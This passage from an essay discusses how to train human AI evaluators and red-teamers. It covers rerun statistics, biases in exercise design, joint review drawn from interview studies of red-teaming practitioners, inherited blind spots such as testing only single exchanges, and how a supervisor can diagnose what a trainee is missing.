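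Feedback has to be reliable to be useful. In the invented case, the evaluator changed the set-up, ran six failed tasks again and got three successes. If each task had a one-in-five chance of succeeding on any new attempt, she would get three or more successes about 10% of the time without changing anything. A trainee who concludes from one rerun that the change worked could learn to rely on something that has no effect, so she should also run the six tasks several times with the old set-up.

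Exercises are also limited by what their makers thought of. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that automated red-teaming tools similarly need experts from many fields to supply example problems and principles first, because a tool has no earlier data to start from in a new field. The first set of training exercises would depend on such experts too. If one person makes them all, the trainee may just learn his habits, such as always hiding the fault in the last line of the instructions. She could do very well on 100 of his exercises and still be confidently wrong about a new model.

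### Supervised work and joint review

Two evaluators who want a shared view of fair help could each judge the same cases and compare their answers. Researchers who study red-teaming already work this way. In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, the two interviewers each labelled the first few interviews alone and drew up a list of categories. They then compared lists, discussed the differences and agreed on one version, which they used for the remaining interviews. They went back to the earlier interviews where necessary.

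Feffer and colleagues had three people review overlapping sets of instructions, and treated disagreements as something to discuss rather than as measurement errors. One category, definitions of harm, turned out to overlap with examples and with the criteria for judging success, so two of the researchers reviewed the instructions again to separate them. If they had settled each disagreement by majority vote, they might not have noticed that the category was unclear.

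An evaluation team could do the same with the sentence about Britain. Each member would first decide alone whether it was fair, so that the trainee didn't just copy the most senior person. One might say that any programmer joining the project would know where its users lived. Another might reply that a good programmer would have worked it out from the other dates in the file, which was the point of the task. The team would record its decision, the reasons and the date. It could also report both scores, 20 without the sentence and 22 with it, so that readers could apply their own standard. The company would still have to decide which score counted towards its promise.

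Joint review covers only the cases that somebody thinks to bring. Working beside an experienced evaluator also shows the trainee what her colleagues ignore, how long they persist and when they ask for help. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews over observation partly because observation can show the tacit side of people's work without showing their reasons. The trainee therefore needs to watch first and then ask for reasons, such as why her supervisor skipped page 12.

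Neither supervised work nor joint review will make her a fast reader of transcripts without a lot of practice. Both also take a lot of a supervisor's time, which is wasted if it goes to explaining folders.

The larger danger is that a community passes on its blind spots along with its standards. Nineteen of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 participants concentrated on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply, so a trainee placed with one of them would have learned to stop after the first reply. Only three described testing longer conversations, even though participants said that some failures are much easier to find there.

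Each person may have a good reason for keeping to the usual practice. One participant chose a dataset that earlier papers had used, to make comparisons with them fair. This is sensible for one study, but if everyone does it, nobody looks at what the dataset leaves out, and a newcomer who asks about the choice will hear a good explanation.

Someone from outside can help, especially someone who reads another language. One participant described a model's answers when asked whether long phone use would affect eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

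### Finding out what a trainee is missing

The three questions can also help a supervisor decide what to do about a disappointing result. Suppose a trainee and her supervisor test the same model on the same 40 tasks, and the trainee gets a score of 12 while the supervisor gets 22. The supervisor could give her the sentences about the time limit, the folder and the missing software. If her score rises to 17, those sentences belong in the manual.

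Next, the supervisor could hand her the ninth transcript and ask whether anything is wrong with it. If she misses the problem until he points to the summary, then sees it at once, she needs practice more than further reading.

With that fixed, she might report 20 and explain that she left out the two date tasks because the sentence about Britain gives away the answer. She hasn't missed anything, so more exercises wouldn't change her mind. The supervisor could tell her that experienced evaluators allow such hints, and next time she would probably report 22. But her objection is reasonable, and if he only corrects her, his colleagues will never have to answer it.
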